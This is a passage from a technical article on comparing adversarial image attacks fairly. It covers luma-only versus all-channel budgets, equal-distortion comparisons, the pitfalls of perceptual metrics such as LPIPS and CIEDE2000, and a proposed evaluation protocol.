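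The defence also reversed one comparison between channels. On the RGB-trained network, medium-frequency luma noise had a slightly lower CIEDE2000 distance than RGB noise, 57 against 60. On the JPEG-trained network, RGB noise had a much lower distance, 69 against 119. This is probably because training on luma attacks made luma a harder target and left colour changes comparatively useful. Sielmann found coarse, coloured structures in that network's gradients, which fits this explanation. But the RGB attack could also use any frequency and avoided the rounding of JPEG coefficients, so colour may account for only part of its advantage.

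## How can two budget allocations be compared fairly?

A fair comparison tests both allocations on the same images and holds either measured distortion or attack success equal. Many published comparisons do neither, and correcting this can reverse the result.

### Equal bounds permit unequal changes

Attacks with the same L-infinity bound differ in how many colour values they push to that bound. Momentum FGSM is a version of BIM that carries its direction over from earlier steps, which tends to push more values to the bound. In Sielmann's comparison of ordinary RGB attacks, Momentum FGSM beat BIM at equal $\varepsilon$ but not at equal perceptual distance.

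Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give figures for a similar pair in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*. On 1,000 photographs with a bound of 16 levels, PGD averaged a PSNR of 28.6 decibels and momentum FGSM averaged 26.9, or typical changes of about 9.5 and 11.5 levels. Momentum raised the success rate from 32% to 43% but also raised LPIPS from 0.155 to 0.289.

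At that bound, PGD looks less visible than most transfer attacks, as an earlier benchmark of 23 attacks had reported. Dai and colleagues instead varied the bound from 2 to 32 levels and compared attacks at equal success rates. Several stronger attacks matched PGD's 32% success rate with much smaller budgets and scored better on the reported quality metrics. Momentum FGSM needed a bound of 22 levels to succeed about half the time, while a newer attack, MDCSMEF, needed 6. The correction made the stronger attacks look better here, although it had made the stronger attack look worse in Sielmann's test.

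Equal bounds are even less informative for comparing attacks on different channels. An all-channel attack with a luma bound of 8 can make every change that a luma-only attack with the same bound can make, and it can also change chroma. With a perfect search, it would succeed at least as often, so a higher success rate would not show that it is more efficient.

### A restricted attack needs its own search

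Attack searches are imperfect, so they sometimes give better results with fewer options. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, one attack fooled a ViT-B/16 on 63.5% of images without a cap on individual changes and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, although the uncapped attack could have made all the same changes. On a ResNet-50, a cap of 64/255 raised the success rate by 4 percentage points after one run and 2 points after five. If a luma-only attack beats an all-channel attack at the same luma bound, the all-channel search is therefore suspect.

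The restriction also has to apply during the search. One attack succeeded on 3.8% of images when the study clipped the finished perturbation to a cap of 16/255, but on 91.9% when it enforced the same cap at every step, which let the attack redistribute its changes. Deleting the chroma from a finished RGB perturbation could likewise understate the success rate of a luma-only attack.

### Which images count?

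Averaging distance over only the successful images makes an attack look better when it fails on difficult ones. Suppose a luma-only attack fools a network on 80 easy images at a distance of 1 each and fails on 20 hard ones. An all-channel attack fools it on all 100, at a distance of 0.9 on the easy images and 4 on the hard ones. The all-channel attack did better on every image, but its average distance is 1.52, which looks worse than the luma-only attack's average of 1. The chroma-shift averages had the same problem.

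*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* compares distances only on images for which both versions of an attack succeeded. For one attack on ImageNet, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate from 89.4% to 85.5% of the 766 images that the network originally classified correctly. On the images where both versions succeeded, the median LPIPS difference was 0.0105 in favour of the capped version, with a 95% interval from 0.0097 to 0.0115. The study reports the drop in success alongside this figure, which matters because paired distances leave out images on which only one version succeeded.

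It also checks whether the capped attack simply used less of its budget. For each image on which the capped attack succeeded, the study summed the absolute changes and set that total as the uncapped attack's budget for the same image. The uncapped attack still succeeded on 97% of these images, but its largest change had a median of 0.457 of the full range, compared with 0.016 for the capped attack. The cap therefore changed how the attack distributed its perturbation as well as how much it used. The study does not conclude from this that people would fail to notice the capped attack's changes.

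*Beyond Attack Success Rate* has a related problem. It counts every wrong answer on an altered medical image as a success, even if the network also gets the original wrong. Its networks had ImageNet weights and no further training on medical images. If such a network guessed at random among seven skin conditions, it would be wrong 86% of the time without any attack.

Errors that were there before the attacks may explain the study's main result, that success was almost uncorrelated with distortion. Across 3,500 combinations of dataset, network, attack and budget, success had a correlation of only −0.11 with SSIM, −0.04 with PSNR and 0.03 with L2 distance. Six of the seven attacks, from one-step FGSM to much more elaborate methods, had transfer rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, success ranged from 32% to 96% depending on the attack. Existing errors would produce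 rates that barely differ between attacks, as in the medical results, and would hide any real relation between distortion and success.

An average success rate can overstate how well an attack transfers if it includes the network used to compute the attack. Dai and colleagues average over that network and seven target networks. If PGD always fools the network used to compute it, its 32% average corresponds to a transfer rate of about 22% on the other seven.

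### Compress both images or neither

Compression can change which attack transfers better. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) compared a low-frequency attack with one that had no frequency constraint, both at a bound of 16. The unconstrained attack transferred better when the target received the images as computed, but JPEG compression reversed the order. Success rates measured with and without compression should therefore be plotted separately.

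The distance measurement can go wrong as well. If someone saves the altered image as a JPEG file and compares it with the uncompressed original, the result includes the damage done by JPEG. Suppose two attacks cause typical changes of 2 and 3 levels, and compression causes an unrelated change of 4. The measured changes are then

$$\sqrt{2^2+4^2}\approx4.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5,$$

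so a difference of 50% shrinks to 12%. Comparing the compressed altered image with an equally compressed original removes most of this error. The distance from the uncompressed original is still worth reporting if a viewer might have that original to hand.

### An attack shouldn't choose its own ruler

PerC-AL's low CIEDE2000 scores are weak evidence about how its images look, because an attack that minimises this formula also exploits visible changes the formula doesn't capture. CIEDE2000 also favours luma-only attacks, though to a lesser degree, because it penalises chroma changes heavily on grey and these attacks avoid them.

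A second metric often gives a different answer about which attack distorts the image less. The attack in *Human Imperceptible Attacks and Applications to Improve Fairness* (2021) had the smallest LPIPS and DISTS distances in its comparison, but larger Lp distances than PGD. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), two versions of an attack weakened a detector equally at the same budget. Their LPIPS distances were about 0.24 and 0.38, but both had an SSIM of around 0.96.

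Tuning can bring the problem back even when the attack never computes the metric. Dai and colleagues propose a modification that works with existing transfer attacks. It maximises

$$J(x+\delta,y)-\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$$

within the usual bound. A second variable, $v$, keeps a record of the perturbation, and each step updates both:

$$\delta'=\Pi\big(\delta+\alpha u-\alpha v\big),\qquad v'=\Pi_1\big(v+\beta(2\delta'-\delta)\big).$$

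Here $u$ is the direction the original attack supplies, and $\Pi$ returns the perturbation to its bound. $\Pi_1$ limits the sum of absolute values in $v$ to $\lambda$, which shrinks every entry and sets the small ones to zero. The remaining nonzero entries of $v$ counteract the largest changes in colour values. The largest change usually still reaches the bound, but probably at fewer places.

Across seven attacks, this lowered LPIPS by 17% on average, while the success rate rose by a relative 1%. For momentum FGSM, PSNR rose by 2.6 decibels, so the typical pixel change fell by about a quarter. The goal was to find Pareto improvements, meaning gains on one objective without a loss on the other. The results mostly met that goal, although the strongest attack's success rate fell by 0.4 percentage points.

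However, they chose $\lambda$ for each attack to give the best quality scores on the same 1,000 images they used for the results. When they ran three of the attacks on a ViT-B/16 instead of a ResNet-50 with the same settings, the average LPIPS gain fell from about 12% to 7%. They suggest that the settings needed retuning for the new network, which would mean that part of the original gain came from tuning.

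### How easily can LPIPS be fooled?

Ghildyal tested metrics on 12,227 examples in which everyone asked had chosen the same one of two distorted images as closer to an original. The attack altered that image until the metric rated the other one as closer. PGD could change each colour value by at most about 4 levels, and a separate attack could change only one pixel. The last two columns cover the examples on which the metric's choice matched people's before the attack.

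| Metric | Agreed with people | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 80% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 90% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS with AlexNet matched human judgments most often before the attack and was among the easiest metrics to attack. Perturbations made against one metric can also change the results of others. On 2,726 selected examples, 20 steps of PGD against the AlexNet version of LPIPS reversed 35% of the VGG version's correct judgments and 24% of DISTS's, but only 8% of L2's. LPIPS and DISTS therefore don't provide fully independent confirmation when they agree.

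R-LPIPS, the retrained metric from Ghazanfari and colleagues, is an attempt at a sturdier ruler. It leaves AlexNet alone and relearns only the weights $w$ on its features, by solving

$$\min_w\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\Big(g\big(d_w(x,x_0+\delta),\,d_w(x,x_1)\big),\,h\Big).$$

The function $g$ turns the distances of two distorted images, $x_0$ and $x_1$, into a predicted human preference, and $\ell$ penalises the gap between that prediction and the real preference $h$. The weights must still give good predictions after an attacker alters $x_0$.

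The gains from R-LPIPS were moderate. On distortions produced by neural networks, an attack of 8/255 lowered the score for agreement with people from 83.5 to 70.0 for LPIPS, and from 83.0 to 75.2 for R-LPIPS. On traditional distortions such as blur and noise, R-LPIPS scored higher than LPIPS under attack (66.3 against 64.2) but lower without one (70.9 against 74.6). On artificially coloured photographs, R-LPIPS scored slightly lower than LPIPS under the same attack (58.0 against 58.7). R-LPIPS is useful as a second check, but it has no guarantee, and these results give little reason to trust it more than LPIPS on colour.

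Ghazanfari and colleagues also replaced LPIPS with R-LPIPS in the Lagrangian perceptual attack and kept the limit at 0.5, which lowered the accuracy of a perceptually trained network from 9.8% to 0.2%. They conclude that the new attack is stronger, but many of the same changes score lower under R-LPIPS, so a limit of 0.5 may allow more distortion. The comparison repeats the equal-bound error with a perceptual metric in place of $\varepsilon$.

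### Nine scores are not nine opinions

Dai and colleagues report nine quality scores to avoid relying on any one. Six compare the altered image with its original, including PSNR, LPIPS, DISTS and TOPIQ. Two rate the altered image alone, and one compares whole collections of images. Their modification improved all nine scores on six of the seven attacks. On the seventh, PGD, the collection-level score got slightly worse.

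That consistency is reassuring, but some of the scores overlap. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, SSIM ranked the perturbations almost exactly as PSNR did, with a rank correlation of 0.975, so using both adds little to using one. The nine scores also include no colour-difference formula, which would be a serious gap in a test of luma against chroma. Dai and colleagues did not test human observers, and they name doing so as the natural next step.

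### What does an LPIPS of 0.067 look like?

A score is easier to interpret when compared with the scores of familiar, harmless changes. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer questions about images. Their perturbations, bounded at 8/255, changed how confident a model appeared without changing its answer. They then measured two ordinary edits with the same metrics they used for the attack.

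| Change | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack, 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Crop by two pixels and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack's LPIPS distance is about the same as the crop's and eleven times that of near-lossless compression. The crop scores much worse than the attack on SSIM, because a slight shift misaligns every edge. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call the perturbation small rather than invisible, because it shows in some images on close inspection.

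Reference changes can also reveal where LPIPS underrates a visible change. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025) dimmed 1,000 images with a brightness factor of 0.5, where 1 means no change. The average LPIPS was only 0.114, although the dimming was easy to see. This may be because LPIPS ignores the overall strength of a network's features. A luma-only attack that darkens large areas smoothly might get a misleadingly low score for the same reason. The study of image detectors found that JPEG compression could also have a low LPIPS despite obvious artefacts, so only light compression makes a good harmless reference.

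### A protocol for luma-only and all-channel budgets

The following steps are a way to decide whether an attack on a particular network should change luma alone or all three channels, while avoiding the errors above.

1. Take 1,000 photographs and keep those the network labels correctly, say 800. Use all 800 for every success rate, including the grey ones. Set aside other photographs for tuning.
2. For the all-channel attack, try chroma bounds of 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the luma bound on the tuning photographs, because a little chroma may work better than an equal split. Choose one ratio for each metric and then leave it alone.
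3. Give both attacks the same loss, number of steps and number of restarts, and enforce the channel bounds at every step. Double the steps until the success rates stop rising. At equal luma bounds, the all-channel attack should succeed at least as often. If it doesn't, improve its search.
4. Save each result in the format the network will receive, reload it, and measure both success and distance on the reloaded image. If the target compresses its inputs, run a separate comparison with compressed originals.
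5. Repeat at eight or so budgets and draw success-distance curves for CIEDE2000 per pixel and for LPIPS, with R-LPIPS and L2 as checks. Average each distance over all 800 images, whether or not the attack succeeded. Mark the scores of light JPEG compression, a slight dimming and a slight tint on the same axes.
6. Choose budgets at which the two attacks have the same average distance, and count which images each one fooled.

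The last step might give these results:

| Equal average distance in (invented data) | Both succeed | Only luma-only succeeds | Only all-channel succeeds | Luma-only advantage, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIEDE2000 | 440 | 80 | 40 | 5.0 points (2.3 to 7.7) |
| LPIPS | 450 | 46 | 54 | −1.0 point (−3.5 to 1.5) |

If $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of images that only one attack fooled, and $n$ is 800, the advantage is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

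$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}.$$

For the CIEDE2000 row, this is 1.4 percentage points. Treating the two sets of results as coming from different photographs would give 2.4 points and an interval from 0.3 to 9.7 points.

With these numbers, luma-only is the more efficient allocation under CIEDE2000, and LPIPS shows no clear difference. Averaging the two advantages would make no sense, because the metrics give different estimates of how visible colour noise is. The 440 images on which both attacks succeeded at equal CIEDE2000 distance would suit the test that Sielmann suggested, in which observers choose the altered copy that looks closer to the original. If they pick each copy about equally often, CIEDE2000 weights the two kinds of noise about right for these images, and the luma advantage it shows is more credible. If they mostly pick the all-channel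 copy, CIEDE2000 overestimates how visible colour noise is, and the luma advantage is at least partly an artefact of the metric.
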